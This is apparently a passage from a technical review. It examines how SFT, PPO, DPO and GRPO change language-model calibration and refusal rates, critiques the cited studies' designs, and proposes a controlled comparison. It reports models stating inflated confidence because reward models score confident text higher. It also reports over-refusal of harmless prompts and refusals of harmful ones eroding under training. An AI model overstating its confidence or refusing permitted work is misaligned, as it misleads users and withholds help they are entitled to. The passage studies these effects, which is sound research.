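The model still has higher confidence on the easy questions, so its confidence is as useful as before for finding likely mistakes. AUROC measures this usefulness as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help at all. In the example, AUROC is 0.70 both before and after training.

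ECE can also fall without the model's confidence becoming more informative. If a model is 100% confident in every answer, its ECE equals its error rate. Raising its accuracy from 75% to 80% lowers the ECE from 0.25 to 0.20, although its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. A fall in ECE is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy and AUROC.

### The GPT-4 curves

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made it widely known that post-training can worsen calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's did not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits the GPT-4 report with the first observation that calibration gets worse after RLHF.

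The two curves compare GPT-4's base model with its chat model. Between the two, OpenAI changed the training data and used SFT as well as reinforcement learning. It did not publish a curve for the SFT checkpoint, so we can't rule out that the loss of calibration began during SFT. The curves also cover only answer probabilities, so they don't establish that GPT-4 became worse at stating its confidence in words.

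### How rewards sharpen probabilities

A reward for correct answers can make a calibrated model overconfident even if the reward is never wrong. Suppose the model can't tell which of the hard questions from the example it is getting wrong. Let q be the probability that it gives its favoured answer, which is right 60% of the time.

Suppose a model answers A with probability q on a set of two-answer questions where A is right 60% of the time. SFT on the correct answers has an average loss of −0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q). This is lowest when q is 0.6, so SFT trains the model towards a calibrated probability. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one averages 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest when q is 1, so maximising the reward trains the model towards certainty.

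The KL penalty limits this. At the optimum of the shared objective, the odds of the favoured answer equal the reference model's odds times exp(0.2/β) for the hard questions and exp(0.8/β) for the easy ones.

| | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on hard questions (60% right) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Confidence on easy questions (90% right) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
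| ECE | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

DPO behaves similarly, because its optimum amplifies majority preferences as β falls. Suppose each pair compares the right answer with a wrong one, and the favoured answer wins 60% of the pairs for the hard questions. If the reference model is evenly split between the two answers, the favoured answer's probability at the optimum is 0.6 at β = 1 and above 0.999 at β = 0.05. The same pairs can therefore produce either a calibrated or an extremely overconfident model, depending on β.

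Xie and colleagues argue that SFT matches the frequencies in its data, while PPO, GRPO and DPO sharpen the distribution. They say even a slight advantage eventually produces near-certainty, but this is true only if the drift penalty is weak.

These calculations apply when training rewards the answers being measured. Ordinary preference tuning rewards whole chat responses, so the calculations alone don't explain overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. Xiao and colleagues propose that preference collapse, the tendency to exaggerate a majority preference between two responses, spreads to the options A to D. The model would then put most of its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about how training generalises, which the formula for the optimum doesn't establish.

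### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models may also raise stated confidence by giving higher scores to confident text. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. They added instructions explaining a confidence scale from 0 to 10, then appended a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

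When two responses were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high score, for both the better and the worse responses. When the better response had the low score and the worse response the high one, the models ranked the worse response higher much more often than without scores. The test covered a separate reward model and Tülu 2 7B after DPO, using the reward implied by Tülu's probabilities.

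Leng and colleagues also compared released SFT models with versions trained further by PPO or DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the SFT models gave a wider range of confidence scores, while the later versions mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. Since each comparison begins with an SFT checkpoint, SFT alone can't explain the shift.

However, the shift did not reliably raise ECE. In the main experiments, Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO and tested it on six datasets, each once with direct answers and once with written reasoning. They describe calibration as worse after ordinary PPO, but the PPO model's ECE was lower than the SFT model's in nine of the 12 tests. With Mistral-7B answering directly, PPO raised ECE on five of the six datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

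Higher accuracy explains part of this. On CommonsenseQA, PPO raised Llama's accuracy from 72% to 76% and lowered its ECE from 0.21 to 0.17. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so the average stated confidence was at most 93% before PPO and 94% after it, which left little room for it to rise.

The training prompts in the ordinary PPO run also included no requests for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias toward high scores couldn't affect them directly. In another run, Leng and colleagues added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the ordinary reward model. The table gives averages over the six datasets for Llama3-8B with direct answers, including two corrected methods, PPO-M and PPO-C.

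| | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy | 51% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Once the reward model could score the stated confidence numbers, calibration got worse, and the numbers barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This result is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the comparison between SFT and ordinary PPO. The effect was less consistent with Mistral-7B, so it may depend on the reward model or the starting model.

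PPO-M corrects the reward model before PPO begins. Leng and colleagues fine-tune it on copies of the same response with high and low scores, using the loss

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

The reward model learns to score high confidence higher on better responses and low confidence higher on worse ones. Adding the same two terms to the DPO loss gives a method called CDPO. Leng and colleagues report that it lowers ECE compared with ordinary DPO without reducing accuracy.

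PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The adjusted reward is

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0.5. A response with a reward of 1.5 then earns 2.3 if the model states 90% confidence, and 0.9 if it states 20%. For a response with a reward of −0.5, the adjusted rewards are −1.3 and 0.1.

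Both methods lowered ECE, but their average AUROC hardly differs from the SFT model's. The corrected models mainly stated confidence that was lower or better matched to their accuracy, but that confidence was not much better at separating correct answers from mistakes. PPO-C also encourages extreme confidence because its reward is linear in s. When a response is expected to score above average, even slightly, stating 100% confidence maximises the reward.

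A different reward would avoid this. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward 1 − (c − s)² is highest on average when s equals the chance of being right. Whether reinforcement learning produces overconfidence therefore depends on what the reward measures. Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, this reward requires known answers.

### Calibration after DPO and its repair

Xiao and colleagues tried to restore the calibration of answer probabilities in four released chat models. One method, temperature scaling, divides the scores that produce the probabilities by a single number chosen on separate questions. It reverses uniform sharpening without changing which answer is most probable. Their own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is SFT on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

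The table gives the ECE on new questions from the three fine-tuning datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used for fine-tuning.

| Model | Released model | Temperature scaling | CFT | ARC, released model | ARC, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
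| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error on the first set of questions, so adjusting a single temperature value could correct much of the sharpening in the models' output probabilities. CFT reduced the error more on those questions and also raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. CFT also helped on ARC-Challenge, which suggests that the models had learned more than the answer frequencies of the training datasets, although the ARC-Challenge questions had the same multiple-choice format.

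The size of the improvement depends partly on how many confidence bins one uses to calculate ECE. With 14 bins instead of ten, OLMo 2's ECE on ARC-Challenge fell from 0.091 to 0.057 after CFT, a much smaller gain than the one in the table. A model with a low ECE can also be inaccurate. When Xiao and colleagues trained the models only to reduce calibration error, ECE came close to zero but accuracy fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options.

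The repair doesn't establish what caused the overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues plot the ECE of the Tulu model at each training stage, but their main comparison of four models omits the base and SFT checkpoints. They also chose poorly calibrated models, and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B partly, they say, because it was decently calibrated in their tests. The four models therefore can't show how often preference tuning causes the problem.

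Vicuna is an especially poor example of overconfidence from preference tuning. Xiao and colleagues label it an RLHF model, but they also write that its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their chats, which is SFT. Vicuna may have become overconfident by imitating a preference-tuned assistant, or SFT itself may have caused the overconfidence.

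### SFT, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3-4B

Xie and colleagues compared training methods more directly by training an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO. Each method used 5,000 training examples from each task and ran for 1,600 steps. They measured confidence using answer probabilities for four classification tasks, and self-checks for GSM8K and for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with and without supplied documents.

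| Average over seven tests | Before | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that SFT restored reliable confidence while GRPO and DPO degraded it. SFT was clearly best, but GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE on all seven tests compared with the starting model. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, so only DPO's lower AUROC supports the word "degraded". That drop came almost entirely from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tests, average AUROC was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. Few GSM8K answers were wrong, so its AUROC depends on a small number of mistakes.

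Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. This explains the classification results well but not the TriviaQA results, as the average confidence calculated from their published bins shows.

| | Before | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classification tasks, accuracy | 82.0% | 88.7% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Four classification tasks, confidence | 98.5% | 88.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
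| TriviaQA without documents, accuracy | 54.2% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| TriviaQA without documents, confidence | 72.1% | 54.2% | 49.7% | 52.9% |

On the classification tasks, GRPO and DPO pushed confidence even closer to 100%, but the starting model was already so confident that its overconfidence had little room to grow. On TriviaQA, both methods removed the excess confidence on average, while accuracy barely changed.

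Their confidence on TriviaQA was still badly calibrated because it was too extreme in both directions. After GRPO, one group of answers was right 44% of the time but had an average confidence of 1%, while another was right 67% of the time and had an average confidence of 96%. This happened because the model earned 1 for a correct self-check and 0 for an incorrect one, so the best policy was to answer "No" whenever an answer was more likely wrong than right, and "Yes" otherwise. In the starting model, confidence became high at a much lower accuracy, when answers were right only about a third of the time.

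The experiment gave SFT an advantage. SFT trained the model on correct labels for the evaluation tasks, with a loss that favours calibrated probabilities for those labels. GRPO and DPO used the same labels only through rewards or pairs. This is a fair comparison of three ways to use labels, but a poor test of the SFT that usually precedes preference tuning. That SFT stage teaches a model to imitate chat responses and doesn't guarantee calibration. In the experiments of Leng and colleagues, for example, the SFT version of Llama3-8B had an average ECE of 0.43 for its stated confidence.

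DPO's training data put it at a disadvantage. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected response was an empty string. Those pairs taught the model to prefer a correct answer to no answer, which it already did, but not how correct answers differ from incorrect ones. The separate pairs for self-checks did contrast the right verdict with the wrong one. Using plausible wrong answers as the rejected responses would have tested DPO more fairly.

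The settings also favoured sharp probabilities. DPO's β was 0.05 and GRPO's KL coefficient was 0.001. According to the formula for the optimum, penalties this weak can turn a modest advantage into near-certainty. We can't tell from these results whether GRPO and DPO would remain poorly calibrated with stronger penalties.

Better calibration made it easier to control how often the model looked up documents. Xie and colleagues allowed a lookup whenever the model's confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because so few answers had intermediate confidence. The SFT model's rate rose from 2% to 84%. But when each model looked up documents for about a fifth of the questions, the gains in accuracy were similar, at 7.9 and 8.3 points, so extreme confidence scores can still rank answers usefully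 even when they are poorly calibrated.

### The training history of Qwen3-4B

Xie and colleagues assume that GRPO was the last step in Qwen3's training, but the report they cite, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), describes a different history for a model of this size. Because of this assumption, they treat the starting model's poor calibration as damage from reinforcement learning, and its improvement after SFT as evidence that SFT repairs this damage.

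Only the flagship models went through the full four-stage process. Their developers began with SFT on long reasoning examples, then used GRPO on problems with checkable answers. A second round of SFT taught the models to answer with or without reasoning. The final stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with some of the rewards coming from a model trained on human preferences.

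The Qwen team used distillation for its smaller models, including the 4B version. These models first learned from responses written by larger models, then went through on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. On-policy distillation, not GRPO, is the last step the report describes for Qwen3-4B.

Even this history may not apply to the model that Xie and colleagues used. Their reference model for DPO was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which was released after the model in the May 2025 Qwen3 report. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists the two models separately. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the earlier model scored 19.1 without extended reasoning and the later one scored 47.4. The later model's training may have ended with GRPO, but the May 2025 report isn't evidence of that.

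The starting model's overconfidence thus has several possible sources. The model could have inherited it from teachers trained with reinforcement learning, or acquired it in a later round of training. The distillation loss could also have contributed, since reverse KL tends to lower a student's entropy and forward KL tends to raise it. The Qwen3 report doesn't specify which of the two its developers used.

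### A fair test, and what holds without one

A fair test would start from an SFT checkpoint with a public training history and confidence low enough to leave room for an increase. Researchers would train it with DPO and PPO on the same prompts, using plausible wrong answers as the rejected responses, and compare the results at similar realised KL. Matching the KL matters because the bound on calibration error from the f-DPO work is too loose to rule out large changes at ordinary KL values.

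The test would also need two more SFT runs, one on ordinary chat responses and one on correct answers to the kinds of questions used for evaluation. The first would show whether more training alone changes calibration, and the second would show how much training directly on the labels helps. Evaluating all the models on unfamiliar tasks, with all three kinds of confidence, would show whether a change is general or limited to the training format. The results should include average confidence, accuracy and AUROC as well as ECE, because a more accurate model can have a lower ECE even if its confidence in its wrong answers is just as high.

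The evidence so far shows that some preference-tuning setups can worsen calibration, but not that preference tuning always does. Many released chat models give answer probabilities well above their accuracy, and maximising a right-or-wrong reward under a weak KL penalty pushes those probabilities toward 0 or 1. Reward models can also give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, and training on those scores made Llama3-8B's stated confidence less reliable when its prompts included a request for it. The changes vary with the reward, the strength of the KL penalty and the kind of confidence measured, so the size of the problem seems to depend more on the setup than on the preference-tuning stage itself.

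## Refusal and over-refusal

Preference tuning can make a model refuse more often or less often, depending on whether raters prefer refusals to answers. Suppose a model refuses a borderline question 20% of the time and raters prefer refusals by odds of 3 to 1. Under the shared objective, the optimal refusal rate is then 43% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 0.5. If raters prefer answers by the same odds, the optimal rate is 8% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 0.5.

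Preference data directly trains refusals only on the kinds of prompts it covers. Many preference datasets contain few harmful requests, so a model's refusals also depend on how training on other prompts carries over to harmful ones.

### Three kinds of refusal

A model may refuse harmful requests, wrongly refuse harmless ones, or abstain because it lacks the information to answer. For example, a model without access to current data may abstain when a user asks for last month's unemployment rate. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used a test with five categories of question that a model should decline, only one of which concerns safety.

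A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests should be reported separately. Comparing the two rates can also show whether training taught a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only made it more cautious. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. If training multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.7 on every prompt, the rates rise to 96% and 40%. The model now looks safer on harmful requests, but it is no better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

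Refusal rates also depend on how researchers identify a refusal. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) used a classifier that agreed with human labels on 89% of 300 responses. A response that doesn't refuse a harmful request can still be harmless. Of 44 such responses in the sample, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user toward something safe.

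### Refusals lost during training for other goals

In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro tested how ordinary preference data affect refusals that a model learned during SFT. They also varied the last text the model saw in pretraining. They started from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, trained on about 49 billion tokens, and continued its pretraining for another 500 million tokens in six separate branches. One branch received general web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts.

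All branches then went through the same SFT, which included example refusals. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, averaged over three tests. The branches also scored about the same on instruction-following and general knowledge, so a developer would have had little reason to expect them to behave differently later.

The table shows how many percentage points of refusal each branch lost in the next stage, averaged over three random seeds.

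| Training after SFT | Web branch | Safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| GRPO on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO on Countdown puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

DPO on the Arena votes also lowered Tülu 2's combined safety score in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues. Here, however, UltraFeedback did more damage. This may be partly because its run was longer, at 469 steps compared with about 160 for Arena. The web branch lost about 0.06 points per step with the Arena data and 0.07 with UltraFeedback, so these results don't establish that one dataset is much worse for refusals than the other.

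The GRPO runs used no preference judgments and rewarded the model for correct arithmetic answers, but it still refused harmful requests less often after training. The loss of refusals is therefore not specific to preference tuning. In these small models, further training with a reward unrelated to refusal was enough to weaken the refusal behavior they had learned during SFT.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the UltraFeedback runs with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and both branches lost fewer refusals. The safety branch still lost fewer than the web branch, although the two ended with similar refusal rates. The smaller losses are an effect of the training setup, since the algorithm and preference pairs were the same.

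### What late pretraining data change

How well the safety text protected refusal depended on when the model trained on it. In two further branches, the model trained on the safety text and a second set of web text, in opposite orders. After DPO, refusal had fallen by an average of 21 points in the branch that trained on the safety text last, and by 36 in the branch that trained on it first.

The two main branches drifted from the SFT model by similar amounts during DPO. On an approximate measure of KL, the safety branch drifted about 10% less, which seems too little to explain the whole difference in refusals.

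The safety text mostly preserved a general readiness to refuse, including some refusals that a developer would have wanted DPO to remove, and didn't make the model better at recognising harm. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the safety branch also refused more of the harmless or borderline prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, than the web branch did. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference between the branches in how harmful their responses were. In a repeat of the experiment with Pythia 1B, over-refusal was the same in both branches after DPO, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. The extra over-refusal may therefore depend on the model.

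These results come from models with unusually little pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint that had already seen 504 billion, the advantage of the safety text fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, which was within the variation between seeds. At four trillion tokens, the advantage was about 0.5 points. The web branch at that stage still refused 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so its refusal rate can't have fallen by more than 15 points on average. A fully pretrained model would probably lose fewer refusals than the early checkpoints did.

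### When refusals are the preferred responses

Refusals can become rarer even when the preference labels favour them. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained them with DPO solely to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every harmful prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was labelled as preferred; otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred response.

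On the training prompts, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts, so a failure to memorise the right responses does not fully explain the drop.

Most of the pairs contained little information about whether to refuse. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the label recorded only which refusal the reward model scored higher. Razin and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to likelihood displacement, in which training on a pair of similar refusals can make both less likely and harmful answers more likely.

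Changing the data prevented the drop in refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses the model represented most differently, refusal rates rose. Less training can't explain the rise, because a model that had barely changed would have kept its old rate. DPO also didn't lower refusal rates when the pairs came from a collection of responses written by various other models and labelled by people.

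Razin and colleagues also added an SFT term to the loss to directly raise the probability of the preferred response. Refusals then rose instead of falling, but by less than with the filtered pairs.

The effect of DPO on refusals can depend on who wrote the preferred responses. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two kinds of safety pairs, both of which used the SFT model's usual response as the rejected one. Pairs with human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. The model learned to decline unsafe requests without these side effects when the preferred responses were refusals the SFT model had written itself, following a system prompt that told it to refuse.

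*Index SLM Technical Report* attributes this to the human-written refusals being very improbable under the SFT model. Training the model to produce such text may require larger changes, which then affect its responses to other prompts. Razin and colleagues also used text from the model itself, but most of their pairs compared one refusal with another. In the Index pairs, the preferred refusal would usually have been paired with an answer. So the contrast within each pair seems to matter at least as much as who wrote the refusal.

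### The same preferences, opposite results

Zbib and colleagues measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately in five models that can write Arabic. Their test contained 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts, all written by people.

SFT on refusals alone quickly made the models refuse almost everything. Three of the five refused more than 80% of harmless prompts after ten training steps, and the other two did so after 30. Adding helpful responses to the SFT data restored most of the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. With ALLaM, one of the Arabic models, cutting the share of refusals from 30% to 5% lowered over-refusal from 28.1% to 17.7%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 94.7% to 92.4%. Longer training also reduced ALLaM's over-refusal at the 30% share, from 39.9% at step 50 to 19.5% at step 200.

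They then applied DPO to the SFT models, using 10,000 pairs of responses to harmful requests, with a refusal ranked above a harmful response, and 10,000 pairs of responses to harmless requests, with a helpful answer ranked above a refusal. The table gives refusal rates for the four models with directly comparable results.

| Model | Harmless, after SFT | Harmless, after DPO | Harmful, after SFT | Harmful, after DPO |
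|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

After DPO, three models refused both harmful and harmless prompts less often, and Llama refused both more often. No model's two refusal rates both moved in the directions that the preference pairs rewarded. In the larger Qwen model, DPO multiplied the odds of refusal by about 0.7 on both kinds of prompt, a nearly uniform drop in caution. In ALLaM and the smaller Qwen, the odds fell further on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so these models became worse at telling the two apart. Only Llama became slightly better at this, because its odds of refusal doubled on harmful prompts and rose by about 60% on harmless ones.

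SFT had done better. In all four models, it raised the odds of refusing harmful requests by a larger factor than the odds of refusing harmless ones. But Zbib and colleagues had chosen these SFT models from many candidates by their scores on the same test, which biases the comparison in SFT's favour.

The SFT data for all four models had the same 5% share of refusals, so the opposite results after DPO may come from the models themselves or from chance. In two earlier DPO runs with Llama, in which the pairs for harmless prompts contained two helpful answers, over-refusal was 29.5% and 74.8%. The runs were meant to differ only in the order of the training examples, which the software had reshuffled anyway. With so much variation, one run per model is not enough to show that DPO makes Llama more cautious and Qwen less so.

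The effect of training also varied with the kind of writing. The harmful examples in the SFT data were in Modern Standard Arabic. On a separate set of prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, SFT raised refusals of harmful requests in all five models, but no model's refusal rate reached 90%. Zbib and colleagues suggest that the lack of Arabizi examples contributed, but they did not test this by training a model on such examples.

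### Abstaining when information is missing

An older comparison suggests that SFT teaches abstention more readily than DPO does. Jain and colleagues wrote roughly 2,000 refusals to questions that depend on the current date or recent events, and added them to the training data for Llama 3 8B. They tested the model on 200 new questions of this kind.

| Training | Refusal rate on time-sensitive questions |
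|---|---|
| SFT without the refusals | 12.1% |
| SFT with the refusals | 66.8% |
| DPO with the refusals | 21.6% |

Refusals made up 1% of the SFT data, which had about 200,000 other examples, and 3% of the DPO data, which had about 60,000. Dilution therefore can't explain their smaller effect in DPO. The learning rate or the number of updates still could, because each stage used its own settings from an existing recipe. There was also no DPO run without the refusals. If ordinary DPO lowers abstention, the added refusals raised it by more than the observed change from 12.1% to 21.6%.

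*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, October 2026) reported a wider comparison with models that read images. It compared the released models with versions trained by SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO on 900 questions that the accompanying image could not answer, such as questions with a false premise. The table gives the share of questions that each model declined to answer.

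| Model | Released | SimPO | DPO | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 20.0% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 38.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 94.9% |

After DPO, refusal rates ranged from 31% to 89%, depending on the model. DPO barely affected abstention in InternVL3-8B but worked nearly as well as SFT in the Qwen model, so a study of only one of them would have reached a conclusion that didn't hold for the other.

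SFT and ORPO, the two methods that directly train the model to write the preferred response, gave the highest rates in every model. This fits Jain and colleagues' result and Razin and colleagues' finding that adding an SFT term to DPO helps. This pattern is the clearest sign that the algorithm affects abstention, but Suresh and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate a mechanism because each method changes many parameters at once. ORPO and SFT may also have moved the models further from their starting points.

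A model can refuse often without detecting what is missing from the image. Suresh and colleagues sorted refusals by their stated reason and separately counted responses that contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer. These mixed responses reached 33% for the smaller InternVL model after ORPO and 24% for Qwen after DPO. The higher refusal rates remained when the researchers excluded them, but many of the models' refusals came with an attempt to answer.

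None of the trained models refused a simple request to describe an image, so training had not made them refuse everything. But a model could pass this easy test and still refuse harder questions that the image answers.

An instruction alone could have as much effect as DPO. When the released models were prompted to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence, the refusal rate rose to 41% for the smaller InternVL model and 65% for the other two. The larger InternVL model could therefore refuse far more often than its 31% rate after DPO suggests. Comparisons of refusal rates need to use the same prompt, because the effect of different instructions may otherwise be mistaken for an effect of training.

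### Effects of the data, the algorithm and the missing PPO runs

The composition of the training data has the best-supported effect on refusals. In experiments that all used DPO, Razin and colleagues turned a large fall in refusals into a rise by choosing pairs whose two responses were more distinct, and the Index developers avoided excess refusals by changing who wrote the preferred response. The starting model and the learning rate can also change the result. Preference tuning itself has no fixed effect on refusals, since DPO both raised and lowered them, and GRPO lowered them without preference data.

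DPO can reduce refusals even when the preference labels favour them. This is partly an effect of the algorithm, because it comes from likelihood displacement. It also requires pairs with similar responses, so it won't necessarily happen in every DPO run.

It is unknown whether PPO avoids this problem, because none of the studies discussed here ran it on the pairs from the experiment by Razin and colleagues. PPO would have sampled harmful answers whenever they became more common, and a good reward model would have penalised them. But most of the pairs compared two refusals, so a reward model trained on them might have learned little about the difference between refusing and complying.

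The existing PPO results don't measure refusal or over-refusal separately. Xu and colleagues found very high safety rates after PPO on Safe-RLHF, but a safe response need not be a refusal. The safety score that Ivison and colleagues used for DPO and PPO combines over-refusal with toxic text. The GRPO runs by Lu and colleagues trained on the model's own responses, but with a reward for arithmetic.

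*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT with ORPO, using the same base models and matched settings. It excluded online preference algorithms because they keep generating new data and updating the reward, which would confound a comparison of training objectives on matched data. The study therefore can't show how PPO affects refusal or over-refusal. The training data were not fully matched, however. SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO needed pairs of responses and trained on 11,179 prompts.

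## A comparison that can separate the causes

Studies of diversity, length, calibration and refusal usually leave at least one possible cause uncontrolled, often how far each model drifted from its starting point. A better comparison would vary the algorithm and the drift independently and control for the other possible causes.

### The design

The comparison needs one base model and one SFT checkpoint, and every later run should use that checkpoint as both its starting point and its reference model. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that when an SFT model has collapsed onto certain outputs, the collapse can carry over into preference tuning. Sharing a checkpoint keeps differences in SFT collapse out of the comparison, but the checkpoint's starting level on each measured outcome must leave room for later training to raise or lower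 it.

Li started from released instruct models because most practitioners do. That works for choosing between algorithms for further training, but measuring the effect of preference tuning itself requires a checkpoint from before any preference tuning.

All runs, including the training of PPO's reward model, use the same prompts and preference labels. Because PPO also learns from responses the model generates during training, the design should include online DPO with the same reward model. The gap between offline and online DPO then measures the combined effect of these new responses and the reward model's labels, while the gap between online DPO and PPO measures the effect of the remaining differences between the two algorithms.

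Each algorithm runs at several KL strengths. Using the same β for both doesn't make them comparable, because β doesn't determine the realised KL. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested DPO and GRPO with β at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and reports that DPO failed to keep to the required output format at low β. But in the standard DPO formula, a β of 0 makes the loss constant, so the model learns nothing, whereas in GRPO it only removes the KL penalty. GRPO also had an explicit penalty for breaking the format, and DPO didn't.

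A better comparison uses settings that make the algorithms cover the same range of realised KL. Rafailov and colleagues came close to this in a task of writing positive film reviews. They ran PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12, DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and SFT on the preferred responses, measuring reward and KL every 100 steps. Researchers could plot diversity, length, calibration error or refusal against KL in the same way.

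The learning rate also needs to stay constant or vary independently, because Piskorz and colleagues found that it affected forgetting in distillation much more than the source of the text did.

Each setting needs several random seeds, and researchers should check that changing the seed changes the run. Li found that three DPO runs with different seeds all scored 51.18% on GSM8K because the software that ordered the training data had used its default seed every time. After Li fixed this, three new runs averaged 49.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points.

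In a separate set of five DPO runs, the standard deviation was 2.27 points. With that much variation, five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more, although Li puts the limit at 1 point. Li's finding that no DPO variant was significantly better than ordinary DPO therefore doesn't rule out gains of a few points. ORPO's average was 4.1 points higher, but the difference was not significant after correcting for 19 comparisons.

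Saving checkpoints along each run lets researchers compare methods at several KL values instead of one. The ranking of two methods can depend on the KL value chosen, since Tang and colleagues found that win rates first rose and then fell as KL increased. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the KL penalty in its PPO experiments acted like early stopping. Models at the same realised KL had the same quality score, whatever the penalty. If this also held for diversity and calibration, researchers could use checkpoints from one run instead of training many runs at different penalties. They would need to test this with at least two values of β, because the result may be sensitive to other settings, according to the paper. They would also still need additional seeds, because checkpoints from one run share a history.

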